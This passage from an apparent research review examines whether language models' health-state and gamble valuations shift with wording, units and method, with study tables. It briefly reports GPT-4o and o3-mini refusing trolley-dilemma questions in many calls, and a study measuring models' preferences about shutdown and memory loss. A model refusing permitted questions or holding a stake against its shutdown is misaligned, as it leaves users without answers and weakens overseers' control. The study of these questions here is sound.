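After one question, her utility appears to be below 0.90 with one wording and above 0.90 with the other. If the questioner continues to her indifference points, the recorded utilities will be 0.86 and 0.91. A cure for ten years of the illness would then appear to be worth 1.4 or 0.9 QALYs, when the correct value is 2.

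The two values of λ are invented, but the direction of the effect matches the evidence. *Testing the internal consistency of the standard gamble* (Oliver, 2004) found significantly higher utilities when the treatment was described in terms of failure rather than success. In *An experimental test of question framing in health state utility assessment* (1998), 182 pharmacy students valued health states against an alternative worded as either a gain or a loss. The wording changed their standard gamble utilities but had no detectable effect on their time trade-offs. The time trade-off result is a little surprising because loss aversion should distort both methods, but a sample of this size could easily miss a small effect.

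Oliver also found that the success wording didn't make people's answers more consistent, which suggests that it isn't simply the better wording. Researchers can check a person's standard gambles for consistency by replacing death with a serious illness as the bad outcome. Suppose Nora values severe pain at 0.7 and a worse illness at 0.4. If a failed treatment would leave her with the worse illness, she should accept a chance of cure r for which r + (1 − r) × 0.4 = 0.7, which is 50%. Oliver found marked inconsistency with both wordings and suspects that the standard gamble provokes strong loss aversion however the questioner phrases it.

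### Larger numbers and other deaths

Even the denominator used to state the chances affects the answers. In *Biased risk perception in health state utility measurement*, Abellán Perpiñán, Martínez Pérez and Pinto Prades gave 200 economics students in Murcia standard gambles for four health states. Half of the students saw the chances of success and death as numbers of people out of 100, and the other half out of 1,000. The codes in the table come from an older, three-level version of the EQ-5D, where 2 means some or moderate problems and 3 means extreme problems or "unable to".

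| State | Mean utility, out of 100 | Mean utility, out of 1,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22111 | 0.790 | 0.902 | 0.11 |
| 11222 | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.08 |
| 22222 | 0.575 | 0.673 | 0.10 |
| 23222 | 0.393 | 0.481 | 0.09 |

Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues favour the explanation that people picture the deaths and neglect the total. A hundred deaths in 1,000 feel like more than ten in 100, so people accept a smaller risk and the illness looks milder. The differences are nearly as large as the gap that Lipman and colleagues found between the standard gamble and the time trade-off in their students. Corrections based on prospect theory can't remove them, because the theory's formulas give a 10% risk the same weight whether it is written as ten in 100 or 100 in 1,000.

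Wording also affects which illnesses count as worse than being dead. In *This Dead or That Dead*, Jakubczyk, Schneider and colleagues had 361 people judge EQ-5D-5L states under six wordings. A lead-time question multiplied the odds of a "worse than dead" answer by 2.7 compared with an ordinary time trade-off question. A wording that drew attention to improvements in quality of life cut the odds to less than a fifth. If 20% of people called a state worse than dead in the ordinary question, the lead-time question would raise that to about 40%, and the quality-of-life wording would lower it to less than 5%. Avoiding any mention of dying made no significant difference. The finding is awkward for the composite time trade-off, which uses the ordinary question to decide who moves on to the lead-time version, because a lead-time question at that point would send more people to the negative side of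 the scale.

### Gambles for money

Tversky and Kahneman describe two ways a chooser could be immune to framing. One is to translate every description into a standard form, such as by always restating the number of deaths as the number of survivors. The other is to judge gambles by their average payoffs, which are the same under any wording. People do neither reliably, but a language model that has learned arithmetic might well do the second.

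*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans choices based on three pairs of money gambles, such as an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500. The researchers varied the order of the options and whether the sums were winnings or losses, and they repeated each question ten times. The models fell into two groups. Those trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose much like a rule that always picks the option with the higher average payoff. The correlation with that rule was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading models of this kind, and below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1.

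The order of the options strongly affected the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models. Training a model to reason therefore seems to reduce position effects, although in Buchanan and Foster's small models these effects grew when the models had to explain their thinking first. The two versions of Qwen 2.5 (7B) support this, since the ordinary chat version fell in the conversational group and the mathematical version fell in the reasoning group.

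The result for gains and losses is harder to interpret, because winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes, not two descriptions of the same one. Ge and colleagues counted a model as consistent if its choice flipped when winnings became losses. Someone who maximizes expected value would flip, choosing a gamble that wins 4,000 on average over a certain gain of 3,500, but a certain loss of 3,500 over a gamble that loses 4,000 on average. But someone who takes the certain gain and then gambles to avoid the certain loss, as prospect theory predicts, also flips and so also counts as consistent. This may be why people appeared more consistent than the conversational models. The reasoning models' choices closely matched those that maximize expected value, which is better evidence that these models were not following the human pattern.

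Some effects did not shrink with reasoning. In some questions, the models saw a record of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stated odds. Conversational models changed their choices greatly. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little, but nearly all the smaller open reasoning models moved well away from the calculator's choices. Some of this may be reasonable, because a record of 20 draws usually doesn't match the true odds exactly. A health version would replace "an 80% chance of full health" with the outcomes of the last 20 patients, which is closer to what a model would see when reading a clinic's files.

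### The story around the gamble

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) put gambles into stories about sport, careers, business and military crises. Each story had a version about gains and a version about losses, and each version offered a safe, a moderate and a risky option with the same average payoff. Payne scored these choices 0, 1 and 2, then subtracted the average score for gains from the average score for losses. A positive difference means the model took more risks when facing losses, as prospect theory predicts.

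| Model | Championship game | Career change | Business merger | Border dispute | Border dispute in French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +1.64 | −0.48 | +0.08 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | +1.68 | −0.60 | −0.24 | +0.56 | +0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +1.80 | −0.56 | +0.08 | +0.64 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +1.84 | −0.37 | −0.20 | +0.43 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +1.40 | −0.52 | +0.12 | +0.24 | −0.16 |

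The top two rows are reasoning models, and their results are much like the rest. The strength of the effect, and even its direction, depended on the story. In the career story, all five models made safer choices when the text emphasised what the person could lose. When Payne removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 only the mathematics, the effect disappeared. Models that worked out the average payoffs more often were not clearly less affected.

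These tests change more than the wording, however. In the championship game, the score is tied in the gain version, but the team is 15 points behind in the loss version. A guaranteed half-point lead could win a tied game with two minutes left, so playing safe makes sense there, as does gambling when far behind. Kühberger distinguishes equivalent descriptions from frames that emphasise different aspects of a situation, and only equivalent descriptions test invariance. Payne's large figure for the championship mostly belongs in the second category. The French version of the border dispute is a cleaner comparison, in which changing only the language moved GPT-4o from +0.43 to +0.12.

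A standard gamble question has to describe where the risk comes from, even if only as "a treatment". A model might well give the same illness a different utility depending on whether the risk came from an operation, an experimental drug or a rescue at sea, even if the odds were the same.

### Trolleys and self-driving cars

The stakes in moral dilemmas are closer to those of a standard gamble. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that sends it towards one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person into its path. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated an experiment by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, who had concluded that a reasoning model was more willing to sacrifice one person for five. The original prompt only named the dilemma and asked "Should I pull the lever?"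 Himmelreich also tried a prompt that described the scene in full and one that asked whether the act was morally permissible, with 100 calls for each. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

| Model | Lever: "Should I?" | Lever: described | Lever: "permissible?" | Push: "Should I?" | Push: described | Push: "permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
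| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o's 14% mostly reflects how often it didn't answer. It refused or avoided the question in 69% of calls, and the rest split almost evenly between yes and no. Himmelreich attributes this to the request for advice, which may trigger a safety refusal. But GPT-4o answered yes every time in the described version, so if that version kept the words "Should I", as the account of the method implies, the request for advice can't be the whole explanation.

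Using the word "permissible" also changes the question. Someone can consistently think that pushing is allowed and still advise against it, so GPT-4o mini's jump from 7% to 92% need not be a contradiction. Its answers about the lever may reflect a bias toward saying "yes", since it also replied "yes" in a version that swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

The reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, gave consistent answers about pulling the lever but not about pushing someone. With the original footbridge prompt, o3-mini refused 86% of the time, but with a full description it never refused and mostly answered yes. A researcher who used only one of these prompts would misjudge how stable its answers were.

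The date of the test can change the answers as much as the wording can. GPT-4o answered yes to the original lever prompt in 30% of calls on 5 March 2026 and in 14% nine days later, with the same prompt, settings and version number. The difference is far larger than chance would produce. Himmelreich suspects a change in the software around the model and regrets not recording the *system fingerprint*, a code that OpenAI returns with each reply to identify the set-up that produced it.

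A model's habit of choosing a particular label can be mistaken for a moral preference. In the Moral Machine experiment, people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, and Takemoto had put such choices to language models. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the apparent preferences. They also found that some kinds of people had appeared under one label more often than the other, so a model that tended to choose "Case 1" would seem to prefer whoever that case happened to spare. With balanced data, some models chose more or less at random in several respects, although they did well on cases with a clear right answer. The models were of the generation of Llama 2 and GPT-4, so the size of the problem may have changed, but studies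 still need to balance their labels.

### Reframing a health-state prompt

None of these four experiments with models used health states, and all the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, but the results still suggest where a standard gamble would be vulnerable to wording. In a money gamble, a model can avoid the effects of wording by calculating the average payoff and choosing on that basis. In a standard gamble, the same calculation gives only the average number of healthy years the treatment offers, and the wording could still affect how bad the pain or the death seems. This may also be why all seven models in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* gave different high-stakes advice depending on whether the odds were presented as gains or losses.

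The test uses three versions of the prompt, which all begin by stating that the treatment either cures the person or kills them. Option B then gives only the chance of full health in the first version, only the chance of death in the second, and both in the third. All three describe the same gamble, so their midpoints should match. In the worked example with 100 calls, chance alone could separate two midpoints by about 0.05, which is the gap between Nora's 0.86 and 0.91. With 400 calls for each wording, this margin falls to about 0.024.

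The researcher can also test versions that give the risk out of 100 and out of 1,000, or that replace the treatment with a rescue. The researcher should mix all the versions on each day of testing, so that a change in the model isn't mistaken for an effect of the wording. If the midpoints differ, the version with both chances is the most defensible default, but the researcher should report the full range with the published utility.

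## Does the unit of the answer change the value?

The unit of the answer changes the value, at least for people. When they have to answer in dollars, people give more weight to the dollar amounts in the question, and they probably do the same with years. That would make time trade-off utilities too high, because respondents would be more reluctant to give up years. In the standard gamble, where answers are probabilities, the same tendency could push utilities up or down. Language models also give contradictory answers when the form of a question changes, though this can happen even when the unit stays the same.

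Both protocols assume *procedure invariance*, which means that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference. Unlike a framing effect, a violation of procedure invariance involves two different tasks, such as choosing between two options and putting a price on each.

### Predictions in dollars and in ranks

*Scale compatibility* is the tendency to give more weight to an attribute that has the same unit as the answer. The idea builds on a 1988 theory by Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic, in which the weight of each attribute depends on the task.

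In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky first tested the idea on predictions. They gave 77 students the 1986 market value of twelve companies, in dollars, and each company's rank by profit in 1987. Half of the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by 1987 market value. The 1986 market value carried 64% of the weight in the dollar predictions but only 32% in the rank predictions.

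Anchoring probably explains part of this. Someone who needs a dollar answer can start from the dollar figure and adjust it, and people usually adjust too little. But a smaller effect remains when people don't have to produce a number. In a second experiment, people used students' grades in one earlier course and class ranks in another to predict how they would do in a history course. Those who predicted grades favoured the student with the better earlier grade 58% of the time, while those who predicted ranks did so 42% of the time. When a new group only had to pick which of two students would get the higher grade or rank, the figures were 56% and 49%. This matters for the time trade-off because its answer in years is usually built up from a series of choices.

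### One student and two bets

Scale compatibility also helps to explain *preference reversal* in gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between pairs of bets and later bid for each bet separately. One bet in each pair had a better chance of winning and the other had a bigger prize. People who chose the safer bet often bid more for the other one.

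A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic records an interview with a student who did this:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result | The student's three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11/36 | 1,600 points | 150 points | 385 points | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35/36 | 400 points | 100 points | 386 points | 400, 400, 400 |

The student chose Bet B all three times, yet always bid more for Bet A. If the bids show what the bets are worth to the student, B is worth 400 points and A is worth at least 500, so the student should choose A. A dealer could exploit this by selling the student Bet A for 500 points, swapping it for Bet B, which the student prefers, and buying Bet B back for 400. The student would then have no bet and 100 fewer points.

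Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that bidders start from the prize and adjust downwards, but not far enough. For Bet A, they start at 1,600 and end up bidding too much. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among visitors to a Las Vegas casino, so the reversals aren't limited to students in a laboratory.

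Two further experiments by Slovic and colleagues suggest that the unit is an important cause. When they replaced cash prizes with things like cinema passes and weekends at the coast, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. In the other experiment, they offered delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but put a higher price on it only 25% of the time. A new group rated how attractive each payment was from 0 to 20 instead of pricing it, and rated the earlier payment higher 76% of the time. People judged one payment at a time in both tasks, but only the prices, which were in dollars, disagreed with the choices.

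### Filling in a missing value

The standard gamble and the time trade-off are *matching* tasks, in which the respondent supplies a missing value that makes two options equally good. Slovic and colleagues used matching with bets. In one question, people gave the chance of winning $125 that would be as attractive as a 33/36 chance of winning $50. Anyone who answers 24/36 must prefer the $50 bet to an 18/36 chance of $125. Two hundred people judged twelve pairs of bets by choosing, by pricing, and by filling in either a chance or a prize.

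| Task | Answers that favour the safer bet |
|---|---|
| Choose one of the two bets | 76% |
| Fill in a missing chance | 73% |
| Fill in a missing prize | 49% |
| Price each bet | 37% |

Under procedure invariance, all four figures should be the same. Scale compatibility can explain why people favoured the safer bet more when they filled in a chance than when they filled in a prize. It can't explain the first row, because a choice has no unit, so its figure should fall between those for the two kinds of matching. Slovic and colleagues suggest a second effect, *prominence*, in which people give the more important attribute extra weight when they choose. In these bets, the more important attribute seems to be the chance of winning. In a choice between a long painful life and a shorter healthy one, it is less obvious which attribute people would treat as more important.

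### Answers in years

Suppose a respondent values T years in a state with utility u at u × T^b, where b is the weight on duration. If an answer in years raises b above 1, the respondent finds ten years in the state as good as x healthy years when

u × 10^b = x^b, so x/10 = u^(1/b)

With u = 0.7 and b = 1.5, the answer is 7.9 years, and the researcher records a utility of 0.79. Years now matter more than health, so the respondent gives up fewer of them.

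This bias could offset the effect of valuing later years less. Nora's exponent of 0.7 lowered her time trade-off reading from 0.70 to 0.60. If the unit of the answer multiplies her exponent by 1.5, to 1.05, the reading rises to 0.71.

Reversing the question, so that the answer is a number of years in pain, can separate scale compatibility from loss aversion. With loss aversion, the reversal lowered Nora's reading from 0.82 to 0.54, but with scale compatibility the reading is 0.79 both ways, because both answers are in years. A researcher who combined the forward and reversed answers could therefore remove the effect of loss aversion and still get a utility that is too high.

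To reverse the effect of scale compatibility, the researcher would need to ask for an answer in units of health. For example, they could ask how bad a person's pain could get before ten years of it were no better than seven healthy years. The respondent would now give the extra weight to health and so stop at a fairly mild state. That state might have a true utility of 0.79, but the researcher would record it as 0.70.

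### Answers in probabilities

In a standard gamble, the answer contains two probabilities, because a 70% chance of full health is also a 30% chance of death. Without any bias, the possible gain from a cure and the possible loss from death balance when

p(1 − u) = (1 − p)u

Suppose that u = 0.7 and the unit of the answer makes the respondent give probabilities 1.5 times as much weight. If the respondent thinks mainly about the chance of a cure, only that chance gets the extra weight, and the answer falls to 0.61. If the respondent thinks mainly about the risk of death, only that risk gets it, and the answer rises to 0.78. If both probabilities get the extra weight, the effects cancel and the answer stays at 0.70.

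Asking "What chance of full health would you need?" may therefore give lower utilities than asking "What risk of death would you accept?" Oliver's finding that utilities rose when the wording emphasised failure fits this pattern, but it fits loss aversion equally well. Giving the risk of death an extra weight of 1.5 has the same effect on the formula as setting the loss aversion parameter λ to 1.5, so we can't distinguish the two explanations from standard gamble answers alone.

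### Reversals over health

In 2002, Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto tested for both loss aversion and scale compatibility in medical trade-offs. They found both, but the size of each varied from one trade-off to another, and most individuals did not consistently show either. A single correction for scale compatibility would therefore be hard to justify, as would a single λ.

In 1997, Peep Stalmeier, Peter Wakker and Thom Bezembinder reported that many people would rather live for ten years with a migraine on four days of every week than for twenty years with the same migraines. But when asked how many healthy years would be as good as each life, they usually gave a higher number for the twenty years. Extra weight on duration can't explain this, because if someone thinks more years with migraine make a life worse, that extra weight should make the longer life look even worse.

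A rule of thumb could explain it. Someone who feels that migraine halves the value of life might equate ten years with migraine to five healthy years, and twenty to ten, without noticing that they would rather live ten years with migraine than twenty. These answers would pass the usual check for constant proportional trade-off, because both give a utility of 0.5. A language model that applied the same rule would also look consistent across time horizons.

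In 2009 Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades found preference reversals between two kinds of choice task in large samples of the Spanish public. Participants didn't give a number in either task, so the unit of the answer can't have caused the reversals. Replacing numerical answers with choices may reduce one bias, but different methods may still give different results.

### What respondents look at

If years weigh more in a time trade-off, people might also spend longer looking at them. Lipman and Pachur, in *Decision processes underlying health state valuation*, tested this online with 167 people in the UK. The respondents valued four conditions with both methods. They had to click on a box to see each piece of information in a question, and the software timed how long each box stayed open.

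| Condition | Mean time trade-off utility | Mean standard gamble utility |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Wheelchair use | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Arthritis | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Depression | 0.51 | 0.56 |

In the time trade-off, respondents divided their attention almost equally between duration and health. On an index where 1 means an equal share, duration scored 1.01 and health 0.99. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but a separate analysis of individual opening times found a significant difference. In the standard gamble, duration scored 0.78, health 1.16 and probability 1.07. People who looked longer at durations also gave higher time trade-off utilities and had a smaller gap between their time trade-off and standard gamble utilities. Lipman and Pachur see this as support for scale compatibility.

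The support is weak. The correlation between attention to duration and time trade-off utilities was 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. People who care a lot about living long might both look at durations for longer and refuse to give up years, even if attention had no effect. A simple explanation for the low duration score in the standard gamble is that every duration there was either ten years or "now", so respondents soon had no reason to check. Respondents also never gave an answer in years. They chose between two options each time, and the utilities were estimated from those choices with a statistical model. At most, the experiment shows that people look at whatever varies from one question to the next.

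### Choices and prices from language models

A preregistered experiment from May 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for the reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people. It used 28 pairs of bets, each with a safer bet for a small prize and a riskier bet for a larger one. In three separate calls, a model chose between the two bets and set a selling price for each. The experiment took 25,920 calls, because it also included eight pairs in which one bet was plainly better and repeated every question ten times in each combination of three prompt formats and two reasoning settings.

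Write c for the share of calls in which the model chooses the safer bet, and v for the probability that a randomly drawn price for the safer bet is higher than one for the riskier bet, with ties counted as half. The disagreement rate is

I = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

Suppose a model chooses the safer bet in eight calls out of ten. It prices the riskier bet higher 60% of the time, the safer bet higher 30% of the time, and the two equally 10% of the time. Then c = 0.8, v = 0.35 (counting each tie as half), and the disagreement rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59%.

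Pure noise would also produce a high rate. A model that chose at random and priced at random would score 50%. The experiment therefore also reports the smallest disagreement that any pairing of the choices and prices would allow, which is the difference between c and v. It would be zero for the random model and is 45 percentage points in the example. These are the averages with the main prompt format:

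| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Safer bet chosen, riskier bet priced higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Riskier bet chosen, safer bet priced higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Smallest possible disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Most disagreements went in the direction seen in people. More reasoning lowered the disagreement rate in all four models, but much of the improvement seems to have come from less random variation, since the rate fell by 17.7 points while the smallest possible disagreement fell by only 7.1. Models rarely contradicted themselves on pairs where one bet was plainly better, so the problem arises mainly when one bet has a higher chance of winning and the other has a bigger prize.

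Some of the pairs had nearly equal average payoffs, which makes these figures harder to interpret. A model that priced both bets at the same average and always chose the safer one would score 50%, all of it in the human direction, without contradicting itself. This is plausible because Marks and Vollberg found that most models usually took the certain option when the averages were equal. We can't tell from the overall averages how much of the disagreement comes from such pairs.

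The experiment's author suggests scale compatibility as one explanation, since asking for a price may draw attention to the prize. Another is that different prompts trigger different ways of answering, each consistent on its own. A model may also have learned the pattern from published examples of preference reversal. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations or show exactly what the higher reasoning setting changed. Answers were about ten times longer on average at that setting, but Gemini became more consistent without writing more.

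### Two questions in the same unit

The contradictions also appear when the unit stays the same. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models two kinds of question about a person with stated preferences, both to be answered in dollars. In one, the models had to give the most that the person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In the other, they saw two offers with listed prices and had to say how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally good.

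Subtracting each option's price from the most someone would pay for it should give the price change that makes two options equally good. Suppose flight A costs $220 and flight B costs $360, and a model estimates that the traveller would pay at most $300 for A and $400 for B. Flight A then leaves the traveller $80 better off and flight B $40, so B would have to be $40 cheaper to be as good as A. If the model instead gives a reduction of $90, its answers disagree by $50, or 17% of the average listed price. If it gives an increase of $20, its answers to the two kinds of question rank the flights differently.

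Ford and colleagues made 48 such comparisons for each model, with 15 calls per question. They also fitted a single set of dollar values to all of each model's answers. The table gives the typical error that remained after this fit, as a percentage of the listed prices, followed by the number of comparisons with a statistically clear disagreement and the number with a clear reversal.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Disagreements (of 48) | Reversals (of 48) |
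|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

The errors for flights and apartments are small enough for many applications. The hotel errors are much larger, but the hotel questions were unusual because they combined three star ratings with prices of $100, $550 and $1,000 a night, so a question could describe a half-star room for $1,000. Qwen has the fewest clear disagreements but the largest hotel error, which suggests that its answers vary more between calls, making disagreements harder to detect.

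A second test broke a comparison into steps. The compensation for going from offer A to offer C should equal the compensation for going from A to B plus that for B to C. The two amounts clearly disagreed in 6% to 69% of these comparisons, depending on the model. In a small follow-up, all six models had larger average errors when Ford and colleagues split the same change into eight or sixteen steps instead of two. This is a reason to be careful about adding up many small trade-offs between health states, for example from slight to moderate pain and then from moderate to severe.

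The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person whatever they buy, an assumption that would fail for someone on a tight budget. Ford and colleagues also collected no answers from people, so it isn't clear whether the models are less consistent than the people they are meant to represent.

### Ratings, abstentions and other ways of asking

Models' ratings agree with their choices fairly well. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) had 35 set-ups of open-weight models rate possible responses to 5,144 situations one at a time, then choose between the same responses in pairs. Only 17 set-ups gave enough usable answers for the comparison. In the median set-up, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with tied ratings counted as half. The result passed every check for ten set-ups, all using models trained to follow instructions.

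Chetvergov and colleagues scored each model's ratings, choices and free answers for ten basic human values, such as security and benevolence. Ratings agreed more closely with choices (median rank correlation 0.73) than with free answers (0.43). The result for free answers also depends on the software that scored the text, which found usable evidence of values too rarely to support a firm conclusion. The order of the options affected choices here too. In the 18 set-ups with enough data, the share of choices that went to the first option ranged from 39% to 66%.

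Letting a model abstain can change the result more than any of this. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. The stated ranking came from abstract questions about which of two values matters more, and the revealed ranking came from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. In some tests the models had to pick a side, and in others they could also reply "equal preference" or "depends".

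When models had to pick a side in both tasks, the rank correlation between the tasks varied widely across models. Allowing neutral replies only to the abstract questions raised it, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 (405B). When both tasks allowed neutral replies, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

These changes come partly from the scoring. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral replies out of the rankings, and at least 48% of each model's replies to the abstract questions were neutral. Dropping them keeps the strongest preferences, which are the most likely to also show up in the dilemmas. Dropping them from both tasks can leave too few decisions to rank 16 values. A health study that counts ties as half-choices keeps the information in neutral replies, which matters most near the indifference point.

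Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, estimated how much measured preferences depend on the method rather than the model. Eight models judged 15 outcomes that would affect them, such as shutdown or losing their memory between conversations, through five kinds of question. These included forced choices, direct requests for an exchange rate, and games in which a model had to give up points to avoid something. The main analysis covered five models because the other three, including Claude, gave too few usable answers. Differences between the models' preferences were mostly specific to the method, which accounted for 87.6% of the variation, while the remaining 12.4% held across methods. Hung calculates that a study would need about 38 methods to measure a model's individual preferences reliably.

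The 87.6% figure leaves out whatever ranking all the models share, so it doesn't mean that 87.6% of every preference comes from the question. The models may well agree a lot about health states, since any sensible model should rate severe pain as worse than slight pain. The warning applies mainly to claims that one model rates an illness as worse than another model does.

### Three methods on the same health states

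A health version of these tests would apply the standard gamble, the time trade-off and direct choice to the same health states. In the worked example, a model had a standard gamble utility of 0.80 for severe pain and a time trade-off utility of 0.69. This gap alone doesn't violate procedure invariance, since Nora's consistent choices also produced a gap.

A third grid can test whether the two answers are consistent. In the model's answers, ten years of pain are as good as an 80% chance of ten healthy years, and also as good as 6.9 healthy years for certain. The researcher now offers the 80% gamble against different numbers of certain healthy years, without mentioning pain, and looks for the midpoint. If the answers are consistent, it should be 6.9 years. Nora would pass this test, because her two answers were 70% and 6.0 years, and she considers a 70% chance of ten healthy years as good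 as 6.0 healthy years for certain.

If the midpoint is instead 8 years, the model's answers are inconsistent, however it values time or risk. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used a similar comparison with a fixed cash amount and found that most reversals came from people overpricing the riskier bet. With 100 calls for each of the three grids, chance alone could move the midpoint about 0.7 years from 6.9. With 400 calls each, this margin falls to about 0.35 years.

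The grids can't test scale compatibility in its strict sense, because the model's answer is always a letter. For that, the researcher also needs direct questions with answers in different units. A useful pair of lives is twenty years in severe pain and sixteen years in moderate pain. On the England values they are worth 14.5 and 14.7 QALYs, about as evenly matched as the student's two bets. In separate calls, the model would

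- choose between the two lives,
- state how many healthy years would be as good as each life, and
- state what chance of twenty healthy years, with immediate death otherwise, would be as good as each life.

Scale compatibility predicts that the longer life will be valued most highly, relative to the shorter one, when the answers are in years. A model might then choose the sixteen-year life but give the twenty-year life a higher value in healthy years. The researcher can calculate the disagreement rate for each unit with the formula for bets, but should report ties separately, because a model that values both lives at 14.5 healthy years and then chooses one hasn't contradicted itself.

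## How closely do models' trade-offs over years and health match people's?

GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, trades years of life against income roughly as Americans do when it answers immediately. When it reasons first, it values a longer life more than twice as much as they do. Whether models trade years against health as people do is still unknown, because the people's answers in that comparison depended too little on health to give a useful estimate. In studies of medical choices, models often predict what patients choose and rank cases much as experts do, but they could do both and still make different trade-offs. A model that matches published health-state utilities may also have simply memorized them.

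### Choosing between finished lives

For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Omar Abdel Haq and four other economists used 28 stories, most of which tell a whole life in three to five paragraphs. One example, which they kept out of the experiment itself, is about Mia, a folk musician who tours with a family band, never marries, collects cowboy boots and dies of meningitis. The researchers varied five details at random:

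- the age at death, from 60 to 90,
- household income, from two thirds to four thirds of a typical figure for the job,
- the year of death, and with it the year of birth,
- a sentence about hardship at work, which appeared in one of the two stories in a quarter of the pairs, and
- a sentence or clause about good health before any final illness, which appeared equally often.

Americans on an online survey platform read pairs of these stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4 then chose between the same pairs, once by replying with a single letter and once after a medium amount of reasoning. As in a time trade-off, neither set of choices involved a probability of death.

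| | People | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with another person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Agreement with that person | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Correlation with own earlier choice | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Agreement with own earlier choice | 74% | 92% | 94% |

Each correlation here is the share of pairs on which two choices agree minus the share on which they differ. GPT-5.4 therefore predicts a stranger's choice better than another person does, but one person is a poor guide to another, partly because tastes differ and partly because people answer somewhat at random. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, about a quarter of them switched.

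Abdel Haq and colleagues separate people's preferences from random noise by assuming that each answer either follows the person's fixed preference or is a coin flip. If a share ν of answers are coin flips, a person's two answers to the same question have a correlation of (1 − ν)². The observed correlation of 0.49 gives ν = 0.30 for people, compared with 0.09 for GPT-5.4's direct answers and 0.06 for its reasoned answers. Without this noise, an average of 80% of people would prefer the same story in each pair.

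On these assumptions, GPT-5.4 correctly infers the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answers directly and 92% when it reasons, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points. The formula treats the remaining pairs as guesses, half of which would be right by luck, so the model's underlying preference would match the majority's in about 93% and 96% of pairs, respectively. A small panel is a fairer benchmark than a single person. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of five people would predict another person's choice about as well as GPT-5.4's direct answers do, and a vote of nine about as well as its reasoned answers do.

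### The price of a longer life

A model can predict choices well and still have the wrong trade-offs. If it always picked the longer life, for example, it would often agree with people who care about both length and income. To measure the trade-off itself, the researchers fitted a regression in which the chance of choosing a story depends on the differences in log income, log age at death and the other details. The value of longevity is the ratio of two coefficients:

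value of longevity = b(longevity) / b(income)

This ratio is roughly the percentage of income that is worth as much as a 1% longer life. Random answers shrink both coefficients by the same proportion, which leaves the ratio unchanged, so it is fair to compare people whose answers are noisy with a model whose answers are consistent.

The published coefficients are multiples of the human ones, so people score 1 on everything. GPT-5.4 scores 1.27 for income and 1.84 for longevity when it answers directly, and 0.89 and 2.02 when it reasons. The ratios of longevity to income are 1.45 and 2.27. Based on the unrounded coefficients, the model values longevity, relative to income, 44% more than people do when it answers directly and 126% more when it reasons.

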